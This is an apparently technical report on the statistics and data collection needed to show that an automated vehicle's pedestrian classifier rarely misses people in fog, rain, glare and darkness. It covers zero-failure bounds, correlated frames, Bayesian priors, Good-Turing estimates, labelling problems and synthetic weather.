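Merging the remaining settings is riskier, because an average over many settings can hide a failure in a few of them. Merging is safest when the settings affect the image in similar ways and would lead to the same decision about use. Results from other classifiers are a poor guide to which settings to merge or drop. For example, the three detectors that Li and colleagues tested met the same requirement at 3,007, 2,266 and 489 of the 4,201 settings.

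### Estimating exposure

Exposure is how often the vehicle meets a condition, or a given kind of encounter within it. For pedestrians in fog, it has two parts:

relevant encounters per mile = share of miles driven in fog × relevant encounters per mile of fog

A relevant encounter is one in which the vehicle must recognise the pedestrian to avoid a collision. Suppose 0.2% of miles are in dense fog and a vehicle has one relevant encounter for every 40 miles of fog. It then has one such encounter in fog for every 20,000 miles driven. Both inputs are invented, and the encounter rate is harder to estimate because people may walk less in fog or cross in different places.

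Weather records can supply the first part, but BSI warns that meteorological reports need interpretation because conditions vary so much over short times and distances. Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres. An hourly total of 5 mm suggests moderate rain even if it all fell in six minutes, at a rate of 50 mm per hour. Fog is often local, so a weather station on a hill may miss fog on the valley road below.

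The sun's position is easier to calculate, because formulas give it exactly for any place and time. At 50° north in late March, the sun is less than 10° above the horizon for about an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset, or about 17% of daylight. If the roads run equally in all directions, the sun is within 20° of the direction of travel for 11% of that time. If the sky is also clear half the time, a low sun lies ahead for about 1% of daylight driving, five times the invented share of fog. Hills and buildings reduce the figure, and commuters who drive east every morning raise it.

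Fleet logs can combine these sources. A log of time, position and direction lets an analyst look up the sun's position and the weather for each mile, and records of wiper speed and outside light can correct the weather station's data. However, a fleet that stays in the depot on foggy days will show little exposure to fog, and so will a log that covers only miles driven with the assistance system on. The assessor needs to know how often each condition occurs where the system will be used and for its intended users, not only during the miles the maker chose to drive.

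Datasets are even less reliable for this purpose. A condition may be scarce in a dataset because the camera cars drove at midday, because the collectors discarded washed-out images, or because the labels include weather but not glare. The condition may still be common on the road. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common.

### How low the miss rate should be

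Exposure also affects how low the miss rate needs to be. A draft of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2021) gives one accident in a certain number of kilometres as an example of an acceptance criterion derived from traffic statistics. To apply such a criterion to a classifier, an assessor has to break the overall risk into parts. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) also takes this approach.

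deaths per mile = relevant encounters per mile × miss rate × share of misses that cause a death

With one relevant encounter per 20,000 miles, a miss rate of 1%, and an invented 2% of misses causing a death, there would be one death per 100 million miles. Liu and Feng give about the same figure for human drivers, but theirs covers every cause of death in every condition. A driverless car with these numbers would reach that rate through missed pedestrians in fog alone. A miss rate of 0.1% would reduce those deaths to a tenth of that rate. The 1% limit is convenient for showing the arithmetic, but an assessor should not treat it as a safety standard.

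### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a classifier's true miss rate in one bin is *p*. If encounters are independent, the chance of recognising one pedestrian is 1 − *p*, and the chance of recognising *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be small when *p* is unacceptable, so that a bad classifier rarely passes by luck. For a confidence level *C*, such as 95%, the requirement is:

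(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives the smallest test that will do:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

For *C* = 95% and *p* = 1%, this is 2.996 ÷ 0.01005, or 299 encounters without a miss. For *p* = 0.1%, it is 2,995. At 95% confidence, the number for small miss rates is about 3 ÷ *p*.

The tester can allow for one miss by adding the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none. For a miss rate of 1%, the sum falls to 5% at 473 encounters.

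| Miss rate to rule out | No misses, one bin | One miss, one bin | No misses, each of ten bins judged jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 5,296 |

The 95% means that a classifier with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It is not the chance that a classifier that passes is good enough.

A classifier that meets the limit can also fail the test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. At 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. The longer test with one permitted miss raises the 0.1% classifier's chance of passing to 92%, so a maker confident that its classifier is well below the limit may prefer that test despite its length.

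Testers must choose between the two tests in advance. Suppose they plan for 299 encounters, see one miss, and decide to continue to 473, hoping for no more. A classifier with a miss rate of exactly 1% then has about a 7.6% chance of passing, rather than 5%, because it can pass at either point. An assessor should ask for the dated test plan and records of every test the maker started, including abandoned ones.

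### Judging several bins together

If ten bins all have miss rates of 1% and each gets a separate test of 299 encounters, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction limits this chance to 5% by dividing the permitted error equally among the bins. Each bin must then pass at 99.5% confidence, which takes 528 encounters without a miss, or 5,280 across all ten.

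The correction is necessary when the assessor will approve whichever bins pass, for example by allowing the vehicle to drive in rain but not in fog. If approval requires all ten bins to pass, 299 each is enough, because any bin with an unacceptable miss rate still has at most a 5% chance of passing. The assessor should choose between these two approval rules before testing starts.

With 729 bins, the test would take 217,971 encounters without the correction and about 695,000 with it, or 954 per bin. The correction grows slowly as bins are added, so the total is large mainly because there are so many bins.

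### From encounters to miles

At the illustrative rate of one relevant encounter per 20,000 miles, 299 encounters take about 6 million miles of ordinary driving. Fifty test cars that each cover 30,000 miles a year would need four years. Ruling out a miss rate of 0.1% would take about 60 million miles. One fleet can collect encounters for several bins over the same miles, so the rarest bin determines the total mileage. Testers can shorten the work by seeking out fog or by selecting simulated tests that are likely to cause failures. However, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that selecting tests this way can underestimate a rare risk without any sign of error.

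The best-known calculation of this kind concerns deaths rather than misses. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure formula, automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

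Measuring the rate takes much more testing than showing that it is below a limit. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, show that the number of tests has to grow as 1 ÷ (*p*ε²), where *p* is the rate and ε is the permitted relative error. A fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to measure RAND's death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence.

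These distances looked out of reach in 2016, but 275 million miles no longer does. Waymo alone had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, nearly half of RAND's figure, and its fleet has kept growing. Tesla has reported billions of miles with its supervised system, but those miles do not fit RAND's calculation because human drivers correct the system's errors.

A large total of miles driven also doesn't establish how the classifier performs in fog. At the illustrative rate, 275 million miles would include 13,750 relevant encounters in fog. That is more than enough for the bin, but only if someone identifies which pedestrians the classifier missed. Counting misses takes far fewer miles than counting deaths because most misses do not kill anyone.

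### Why 120 frames are not 120 tests

A camera that takes 30 images a second records 120 frames of one pedestrian in four seconds. All of them show the same person in the same clothes, fog and street. A classifier that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next, so the later frames add little information. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the results of different frames are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The number of independent tests that *m* frames are worth is approximately:

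effective number = *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 120 frames count as about two tests, and with ρ = 0.9 as only slightly more than one. Someone who counted each frame as a test could reach 299 with three pedestrians. The frames are still useful for deciding whether the classifier recognised a pedestrian early enough, but the result for each pedestrian counts as one test.

*Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) describes the SensorRainfall dataset, which contains 1,231 labelled images from a test track, at distances from 4 to 250 metres. The images show one red car and one dummy pedestrian in four conditions, three of them with artificial rain of 64 mm per hour. The dataset is good for measuring how far away a detector can recognise that dummy in that rain, but it provides a sample of only one for estimating the miss rate over pedestrians in general.

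Separate encounters can be correlated too. Suppose a tester records 300 pedestrians on three foggy mornings, 100 on each, with no misses. Encounters from the same morning share the fog, the light and any dirt on the lens. With ρ as low as 0.05, the 300 encounters provide about as much evidence as 50 independent ones, and 50 without a miss can only rule out miss rates above 5.8%. An assessor should therefore ask how many days, places and vehicles a result covers, as well as how many encounters.

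### When the software changes

A test result applies only to the version of the classifier that was tested. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) points out that a change to most parts of an automated driving system in principle requires repeating the whole road test. In the 50-car example, the maker would probably update the software many times during the four years, so no single version would collect 299 encounters.

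How much an update matters depends on what it changes. Li and colleagues measured an extreme case by using one detector's results to predict where another would pass. The predictions were wrong in 34.50% of cases, compared with 0.95% when they used the detector's own results. Adjusting for the overall difference in score reduced the error only to 12.32%, because different conditions were hard for different detectors. A retrained detector should resemble its old version more closely than two unrelated designs resemble each other. Still, the result is a reason not to accept a better average score as proof that no bin has got worse.

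Saved recordings make tests easier to repeat. The maker can run a new version on the images from all earlier encounters in a few hours, if the camera and its settings have not changed. However, if engineers used those images to train or adjust the new version, it may pass only because it has learned those particular scenes. The maker therefore has to withhold some recordings from the engineers, and even these become less reliable as a test if the maker keeps choosing the version that scores best on them.

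### Using earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound does not use anything known before the test, such as results from the previous version or from a similar camera. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge. The assessor states a prior, which is their belief about the miss rate before the test, and then updates it with the test results. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior that gives a probability for every possible miss rate, and few people could defend one that detailed.

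Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied to road tests of automated vehicles, needs much less. The assessor might say only that they are 70% sure that the miss rate is no higher than 0.1%. Many detailed priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. In that prior, if the classifier is as good as hoped, its miss rate is exactly 0.1%. If it is not, its rate is just above the limit of 1%, where a bad classifier is most likely to pass by luck. After *n* encounters without a miss, the confidence that the miss rate is at most *p* is at least:

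θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Here θ is the prior confidence (70%), ε is the hoped-for miss rate (0.1%) and *p* is the limit (1%).

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Encounters without a miss for 95% confidence that it is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row illustrates the main objection, that the prior can determine the conclusion. Someone already 95% sure needs no tests, and someone 90% sure needs about a quarter as many as someone 50% sure. The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the assessor doesn't specify, but it takes the stated belief as given. If that belief comes from the maker's confidence in its own engineers, the calculation produces a number that reflects this confidence but looks like a test result.

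Running the calculation backwards shows how much the result depends on prior confidence. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1% after 100 encounters without a miss, the assessor must have been about 88% confident before the test. A run of about 2,100 encounters without a miss by an almost identical earlier version might justify that prior confidence, since the zero-failure formula requires that many for 88% confidence. Good results in clear weather would not be enough. When the earlier evidence is weak or comes only from the maker, the zero-failure bound is a safer basis for a decision.

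### Conditions nobody has met yet

These calculations apply only to bins that somebody thought of and managed to fill. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, ISO 21448 also requires evidence that a vehicle is sufficiently unlikely to meet unsafe situations that nobody knows about. Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 building on work by Alan Turing, partly addresses this requirement.

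Suppose a fleet logs *n* encounters and sorts each into a detailed combination of conditions, such as "dusk, wet road, low sun ahead, pedestrian with umbrella". Let *f*₁ be the number of combinations that appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will belong to a combination missing from the log is:

unseen share ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*

The reason is that removing an encounter from the log removes its combination entirely only if that combination appeared once. This is true of *f*₁ of the *n* encounters, so *f*₁ ÷ *n* is the fraction of encounters that were new compared with all the others.

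In a hypothetical log of 2,000 encounters where 60 combinations appear once, the unseen share is about 3%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimator's average squared error is at most about 0.62 ÷ *n*, or a typical error of up to 1.8 percentage points here. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) states the method in a general form that also covers combinations that are in the log but have hardly any data. If 25 combinations appear exactly twice, the 60 that appear once account for about 2 × 25 ÷ 2,000, or 2.5%, of future encounters.

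The classifier may work well on most new combinations, so an unseen share of 3% does not mean that it will miss 3% of pedestrians. But the tests provide no direct evidence about that 3%, so a claim that the overall miss rate is below 0.1% has to rest on an argument that the classifier will perform about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones.

The answer also depends on how finely the analyst divides the conditions. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied this in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from wearable motion sensors. When they added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to a list of 14 activities, they got 78 combinations, and a larger share of the data fell into thinly covered ones. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the data fell into combinations with fewer than five examples. They found a similar figure in hospital records but did not test driving data.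 An analyst could make the unseen share almost any size by choosing coarser or finer categories, so a maker should fix the categories before counting and explain why they matter to the classifier.

Counting video frames instead of encounters would make the estimate useless. If every pedestrian appears in 120 frames, no combination appears exactly once, and the estimated unseen share is zero however few encounters the fleet has recorded. A log that covers only the summer also gives a misleading estimate, because the formula works only if future encounters come from the same mix as past ones.

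Good–Turing estimation also cannot account for a feature that the log does not record. If nobody notes whether the lens is dirty, encounters with clean and dirty lenses look the same in the log, which can hide a failure caused by dirt. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) calls this "ontological uncertainty" and argues that developers can never completely rule it out for a vehicle on open roads. Unexplained misses are the best clue to an unrecorded feature, so testers should investigate each one as well as count it, even in bins that pass.

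## Collecting and labelling real images of rare conditions

Ruling out a miss rate of 1% in dense fog requires 299 independent encounters without a miss. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) quotes a figure of 0.01% for the share of typical North American driving that takes place in thick fog. That is a twentieth of the invented share used so far, and at that rate 299 encounters would take about 120 million miles of ordinary driving. Collectors therefore go where the weather is bad, pick clips out of a large fleet's driving, or produce the weather artificially. Each method affects which pedestrians, roads and kinds of fog end up in the test.

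### Ways to find the weather

The most direct method is to send a car with sensors to a place and season with plenty of bad weather. Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland over two weeks in February and two weeks in December 2019. People labelled every hundredth frame, or one every ten seconds. Nearly half of these frames showed clear weather. About 1,000 showed dense fog, with visibility below 100 metres, so four weeks of driving produced less than three hours of dense fog. The team found that extreme weather was local and changed quickly, so a crew can easily arrive too late.

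Suppose, as before, that a car has one relevant encounter for every 40 miles of fog. At 30 miles per hour, 299 encounters take about 400 hours of driving in fog. Bijelic and colleagues report that even in foggy regions, visibility drops below 50 metres at most 15 times a year. If each occasion lasts two hours (an invented figure), about 13 cars would need a year to collect the encounters. A crew can save time by circling a railway station where people cross constantly, but the sample will contain few lone pedestrians on unlit rural roads.

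A maker with many customers can collect images from their cars when rare weather occurs. Software in each car uploads a short clip when triggered by events such as fast wipers, fog lamps, or the driver braking hard when the classifier has detected nothing. Suppose a fleet of a million cars each drive 30 miles a day, and 0.01% of that driving is in thick fog. The fleet would cover 3,000 miles of thick fog a day, with about 75 relevant encounters, and would record 299 encounters in four days. Most of the cost is in building the system and labelling the clips. No outsider can collect clips at this rate.

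The trigger that selects clips for upload determines how the collected images are biased. A trigger based on low confidence cannot catch a pedestrian the classifier never detected, and one based on braking works only if the driver saw the pedestrian. The maker can estimate what the triggers miss by uploading clips from random moments in fog and having people search them for missed pedestrians.

Repeated drives along one route help separate the effect of the weather from that of the place. *CATS-V2V* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes sending two cars through each of ten places ten times, in conditions that include fog, snow at night and a low sun at dusk. This is slow because the crew has to wait for each condition to occur at each place. The comparison is also imperfect because the vehicles present can change between visits, as Li and colleagues note in their later work on capability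 boundaries. Repeat visits still leave the sample limited to ten places.

A crew recording on an open road cannot choose how thick the fog is, and *FogDrive* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to repeat a comparison at the same severity. A fog chamber, a closed hall with machines that produce fog of a chosen density, solves this problem. Bijelic and colleagues used one to record a staged scene with a car, a cyclist and pedestrians at visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 metres, under day and night lighting. They recorded 35,000 frames in just under an hour and labelled 1,500 of them, which is more than the total number of dense-fog frames they had from the road.

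Fog chambers are usually only a few tens of metres long, so pedestrians are close to the camera and easier to recognise. A pedestrian 30 metres away in 30-metre visibility keeps 5% of their contrast, the same as one 100 metres away in 100-metre visibility, but covers about 11 times as many pixels. The same few actors also appear in every frame, so a chamber is better for finding the fog density at which a classifier fails than for estimating a miss rate.

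A test track has room for realistic distances and speeds, and testers can safely put a dummy in the vehicle's path. However, the track and its staff cost money, and while testers can make rain with sprinklers, they usually have to wait for natural fog. Repeated runs at one dummy are as closely related as repeated frames of one pedestrian, so a hundred runs give far less evidence than a hundred separate encounters.

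### What the public datasets contain

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis and colleagues recorded several days of video in Switzerland and kept only the stretches with intense fog, rain, snow or darkness. They chose the images by hand, at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. *MUSES*, recorded from November 2022 to July 2023, adds combinations such as fog at night. Gohari and colleagues compared detectors on the X-CAR dataset, which is named after a research car with five cameras. Its 25 scenarios cover four kinds of route in six conditions, plus one campus drive in good light.

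The table counts labelled images, except for *CATS-V2V*, where it counts 30-second clips and assumes that each condition occurs once at each place.

| Dataset | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night or low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ACDC* | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,006 |
| *Seeing Through Fog*, road images | 2,000, half of them dense | 4,000 with snow | Counted with rain | Not counted separately |
| *MUSES* | 583 | 584 | 583 | 1,000, including 750 in fog, rain or snow |
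| *CATS-V2V* | 10 clips | 20 clips | 20 clips | 30 clips |
| X-CAR, labelled by hand | 120 | 120 | 120 | 240 |

The number of images in a dataset is a poor guide to the number of encounters. *CATS-V2V* contains 1.26 million images because 14 cameras each took 30 a second, but the images cover only 50 minutes of driving, about five of them in fog. The X-CAR team collected 1.2 million frames from nearly seven hours of recording, then removed the drives to and from each route and kept two frames a second. That left 156,345 images, with an average of about 11 minutes of driving per scenario.

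Counting people gives a better idea of the available evidence. The 490 *ACDC* fog images that Mahin and colleagues used contain 238 labelled people, fewer than 299 even if each counted as a separate encounter. In X-CAR, people make up 17.7% of the 3,169 objects labelled by hand. If they are spread evenly, the fog images contain about 90. These numbers are large enough to expose a serious weakness, such as a classifier that misses 30 of the 90. But recognising all 90 would only rule out miss rates above 3.3%, and many of these people are too far away or too close together in time to count as independent encounters.

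These images are also hard to use in a formal test. *FogDrive* describes the fog in *ACDC* as uncalibrated, so an assessor cannot reliably sort the images by visibility, for example into a bin of 50 to 100 metres. Sakaridis and colleagues mounted their camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and in clear weather. Their night images therefore contain no reflections from the glass, and any comparison between clear weather and rain includes the effect of the windscreen.

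None of the five datasets covers dust or flooding. *FRED* (2026) notes a lack of public data on flooded roads, despite several reports of automated vehicles failing in floodwater.

### Labelling what people cannot see

Labelling can take longer than driving. Sakaridis and colleagues report an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,200 hours for all of *ACDC*. Brödermann and colleagues report 11,827 hours for *MUSES*, about seven years of work for one person. Both teams labelled every pixel, which takes far longer than drawing rectangles. If each rectangle took one minute, an invented rate, marking one pedestrian in each of 299 encounters would take about five hours. For a test of that size, a bigger problem than the amount of work is marking pedestrians whom the labellers cannot see.

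The measured miss rate excludes pedestrians that annotators didn't label. Suppose 100 pedestrians stand near a foggy road, and the annotators can see and label only 70 of them. A classifier finds 63 of those 70 and 2 of the other 30. Its measured miss rate is 7 ÷ 70, or 10%, but its true miss rate is 35%. The scoring software also counts the 2 unlabelled pedestrians the classifier found as false alarms.

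The clear-weather views in *ACDC* were meant to reduce this problem. The team drove each route again in good conditions, and software matched images from the two drives by satellite position. It kept the matches in order of travel so that, on a route with loops, it would not pair an image with one from a different pass through the same place. Using the bad-weather image alone, annotators left about 15% of the pixels blank. With the clear view and the surrounding video, they could label about half of these. The remaining 7.5% are not used for training or scoring.

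An image of the same street taken in clear conditions shows where the kerb and signs are, but not where the pedestrians were. For people and vehicles, the surrounding video is more useful. An annotator can find a pedestrian who is plainly visible at 20 metres and trace them back through earlier frames to 60 metres. This fails if the recording car turned off before it got close to them.

Better labels can greatly change a score. Brödermann and colleagues tested one network on the same *MUSES* images against two sets of labels. It scored 58.0 against labels that annotators made from the camera image alone, and 46.9 against fuller labels they made with video, clear views and other sensors. An assessor who receives a good score in fog should ask what data the annotators used.

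Gohari and colleagues labelled only objects that people could identify, and before scoring they removed any object less than 20 pixels wide or high. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, because people can't label tiny, indistinct objects consistently. An approval test should instead base the limit on stopping distance, so that a pedestrian close enough to require braking counts even if fog has made them invisible in the image.

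### Labels from lidar and radar

Lidar supplies its own light, so it can reveal a pedestrian whom a camera misses in the dark, but it helps much less in fog. Bijelic and colleagues found that when visibility was below 50 metres, their lidar could measure no farther than about 25 metres. In the foggy *MUSES* scenes, 43% of the labelled objects had fewer than ten lidar points. If annotators rely on lidar, the pedestrians who are hardest to see with the camera may be missing from the labels.

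Radar passes through fog well but gives a coarse picture. The radar that Bijelic and colleagues used can separate objects only if they are at least one degree apart, which is about 90 cm at 50 metres, wider than a person. It can detect an object without showing whether it is a pedestrian or a post.

Transferring labels from one sensor to another adds position errors. In *CATS-V2V*, annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around objects in the lidar data, and software projected the boxes onto the camera images. A spinning lidar takes a tenth of a second per turn, and in that time a car at 72 km/h moves two metres. The team corrected for this by matching each object to the camera frame taken closest to when the laser hit it. They then compared the projected boxes with rectangles that people had drawn on the images of one clip.

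| Method of matching | Average overlap | Objects with an overlap of at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest time for the whole lidar turn | 0.37 | 39% |
| Nearest time for each camera | 0.45 | 58% |
| Nearest time for each object | 0.46 | 59% |

Even with the best method, a detector that drew the same rectangles as a person would fail the usual overlap test on about 40% of objects, partly because the outline of a three-dimensional box is looser than a tight rectangle. The clip also had no strong sun or bad weather, so the result may be worse in snow or fog. These labels could still show whether a pedestrian was present, but an assessor would need a more forgiving matching rule.

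On a track or in a chamber, testers can avoid the problem by recording where they put each dummy or actor, so the label is correct however thick the fog is. On public roads, an actor could carry a satellite positioning device instead.

### Automatic annotation

Large pretrained models can now label far more images than people can. Gohari and colleagues ran one such model, SAM3, on the 155,595 X-CAR images they had not labelled by hand. They prompted it with the names of 14 kinds of object and merged the resulting labels into eight categories. If objects are as common in those images as in the 750 labelled by hand, there are about 660,000 of them, and labelling them by hand at one minute each would take about 11,000 hours.

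Training on these labels improved YOLOv8 by 16 points on average, and by nearly 29 points on the highway in fog. The trained detector also avoided some of SAM3's mistakes, such as labelling a nonexistent vehicle in the fog in one campus image.

Using automatic labels to test a classifier is riskier, because the software can count only the pedestrians the labeller found:

measured miss rate = people found by the labeller but missed by the classifier ÷ people found by the labeller

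Suppose there are 100 people along an unlit road. The labelling program finds 60 of them and the classifier finds 50, so the classifier's true miss rate is 50%. If the two programs fail for unrelated reasons, the classifier will find about 30 of the 60 labelled people, and its measured miss rate will also be about 50%. But if both programs miss the same poorly lit people, all 50 people the classifier finds may be among the 60 labelled. The measured miss rate is then 10 ÷ 60, or 17%.

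The X-CAR results suggest that such programs share weaknesses. The unlit highway was the worst scenario for SAM3, the labeller, as well as for YOLOv8 and Co-DETR. After training on SAM3's labels, YOLOv8 also closely matched SAM3's results. Scoring it against those labels would have measured mainly how well it copied them, so the researchers scored it against the hand-labelled images instead. However, people labelling images can also miss what the camera did not record.

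Human review of automatic labels helps only if reviewers also look for what the labeller missed. For *ObsDriveBench*, Yan and colleagues had two models judge how visible each object was to each sensor and a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refine the answers. Reviewers with doctoral-level training then checked the resulting questions against the sensor data and passed between 97% and nearly 100% of them. The pass rate may be high because the answers were good, but reviewers may also accept plausible answers too readily. For a pedestrian test, people should label a random sample of images from scratch, including some in which the automatic labeller found nobody.

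### How a collection can mislead

If training and test images come from the same drive, a classifier can do well by memorising the street. Gohari and colleagues kept their 750 test images out of training, but the images taken just before and after them, often half a second apart, remained in the training pool. A car at 50 km/h moves about seven metres in that time, so a parked van in a test image probably appears in several training images too. Some of YOLOv8's improvement may come from this overlap.

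Most of the other teams took more care to prevent such leakage. Sakaridis and colleagues split *ACDC* by location across all four conditions, so a street shown in fog in the training images cannot appear in snow in the test images. Bijelic and colleagues kept whole recordings together and used separate regions for training and testing. Yan and colleagues kept the recordings' official split instead of shuffling individual frames. But a split by location can still put one street in the training set and another in the test set when both were filmed on the same foggy morning, with the same light and the same dirt on the lens. An assessor should ask for test drives that differ from the training drives in both place and date.

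Collections can also contain weather that is too mild. Crews may stay at home in a storm, and those who go out may clean their equipment, as the *MUSES* team did. A set labelled "snow" may then consist mostly of light snow on cleared roads. *ACDC* has the opposite bias, because its team discarded the milder stretches. This makes it a demanding test, but an average score on it does not estimate performance in typical rain or fog. *ACDC* also allows only one bad condition at a time, so it excludes rain at night, which is common.

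Bad weather can raise a score by changing the traffic. Bijelic and colleagues trained a camera-only detector on images taken in clear weather and tested how well it detected cars. In the hardest category, which includes heavily hidden cars, it scored 67.8 in clear weather and 75.0 in dense fog. They explain that scenes in bad weather can be simpler, with fewer vehicles and larger gaps between them, so fewer cars hide one another. Annotators may also have left out cars they could not see in the fog. To measure the effect of the fog itself, an assessor should compare objects of the same kind at the same distance, equally hidden by other objects.

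A public test set becomes less useful as developers work with it. The *ACDC* and *MUSES* teams keep the labels of their test images (2,000 and 750 respectively) secret, and developers submit their results to a website for scoring. But the images are public, so a developer can have a large model label them and then train on the result. A company can also include them among the millions of pictures it uses to train a general-purpose network. Even a developer who never trains on the images fits the classifier to the test by submitting many versions and keeping the best one.

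An outsider can rarely prove that this has happened, because few companies list every image they used. The best protection is a small private set recorded after the classifier was finished, in places the maker did not choose. A lower score on the new images may only mean the new roads are harder. But if the assessor runs several classifiers on both sets and one classifier's score drops much more than the others, earlier exposure to the public images or the places they show probably raised its score on the public set.

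## Testing with artificial weather and searching for the point of failure

Artificial weather is fog, rain, snow, glare or darkness that software adds to an image or generates along with the rest of the scene. Fog added to a clear image comes with complete labels, because people marked the pedestrians before the fog hid them. The tester can also try several fog densities on the same street. Artificial weather can fill a condition bin with 299 encounters in an afternoon. However, a classifier that recognises all 299 pedestrians may still miss people in real fog, and the risk depends on how the software makes the weather.

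### Image filters

The simplest software applies a filter to an image without using the distances to objects in it. A widely used set called Common Corruptions contains 15 such filters, including snow, frost, fog, brightness and several kinds of blur and noise. The tester chooses a filter and one of five levels of severity.

Filters are quick and work on any picture, but they are crude. The fog filter lays a similar haze over near and far objects, whereas real fog obscures far objects more. In the thick fog from the earlier example, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 55% of their contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 0.25%. The brightness filter makes an image lighter, but a test of night driving needs darker images. The severity levels also have no physical units, so a tester can't match "level 3" fog to a visibility of 50 to 100 metres.

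### Edits that use distance

More realistic edits apply the fog formula to each pixel separately. Mohamed and Huang (2026) describe one such program, Clear2Fog, in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. A neural network first estimates the distance to everything in the image. The tester chooses a visibility in metres, which the program converts to a fog density. The program takes the airlight colour from parts of the scene more than 1,000 metres away, usually the sky. It then fades every pixel towards that colour by an amount that depends on the pixel's distance.

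Earlier fog programs often relied on lidar for distances, but its range was too short, so they left distant parts of the scene without fog. Some also tinted the fog blue or green. Mohamed and Huang showed viewers pairs of images, and the viewers preferred Clear2Fog's image to an established program's in 93% of 440 comparisons.

Artificial images that look real to people may still mislead a detector. Mohamed and Huang also trained detectors on artificial fog and then on real fog. With the usual settings, these detectors did worse in real fog than detectors trained on real fog alone, because they retained patterns learned from the artificial images. With larger adjustments in the second stage, they did better than the detectors trained on real fog alone, but by at most 1.2 points out of 100.

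Errors in the estimated distance also change the difficulty of the test. If a pedestrian is 50 metres away in fog with 50-metre visibility and the network estimates 40 metres, the edited image keeps 9% of the pedestrian's contrast instead of 5%, which makes the test too easy.

Other effects are missing from the artificial images. Li and colleagues' edits cover fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, but not glare or drops on the lens. Darkening a daytime image does not by itself add the random noise, motion blur and headlights of a real night image. Edited images also keep the traffic of a clear day, which helps a tester isolate the effect of fog but doesn't show how many people walk in fog or where they cross.

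A tester can check the optics of simulated fog against photographs taken in a fog chamber. *SynFog* (2024) describes photographing objects in an indoor chamber at several fog densities and rebuilding the chamber, its lights and the camera in software. As the fog thickened, the colours in the simulated images changed in the same way as in the photographs. The simulated images also looked closer to the photographs than images made with the standard formula did. This is good evidence about fog in a small, evenly filled room, but weaker evidence about patchy fog on a road with oncoming headlights.

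### Generated scenes

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. A world model is a neural network that generates a scene and continues it in response to actions, such as a turn of the steering wheel. Waymo built its version on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the vehicle's actions, the road layout and the other traffic, and can change the time of day or the weather with written instructions. Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, so Waymo's model can generate scenes that the company's cars have never recorded. Waymo's examples include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded street with floating furniture.

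The instruction "foggy" does not specify a visibility in metres, and Waymo's announcement gives no measurements comparing generated weather with real weather. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that a fully generated scene has no recording to check it against. An edited photograph at least shows a street and people that a camera recorded.

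Labels for generated scenes are also less certain. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, reports generated objects in the wrong places and pedestrians that do not match the tester's description. If the generator leaves out a pedestrian that the tester requested, the test wrongly records a miss by the classifier. The test can also overstate how well the classifier would perform on the road if the generator draws a pedestrian too clearly for the fog.

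Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what its own sensors would record. The simulated weather is then based on a real event, but the model still has to generate the lidar data and anything outside the dashcam's view.

Good-looking video is weak evidence that a world model is suitable for testing. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, ranging from video that merely looks plausible to measurements of how well simulated results predict real ones within a stated range of conditions. They applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with better-looking video followed the vehicle's actions less well.

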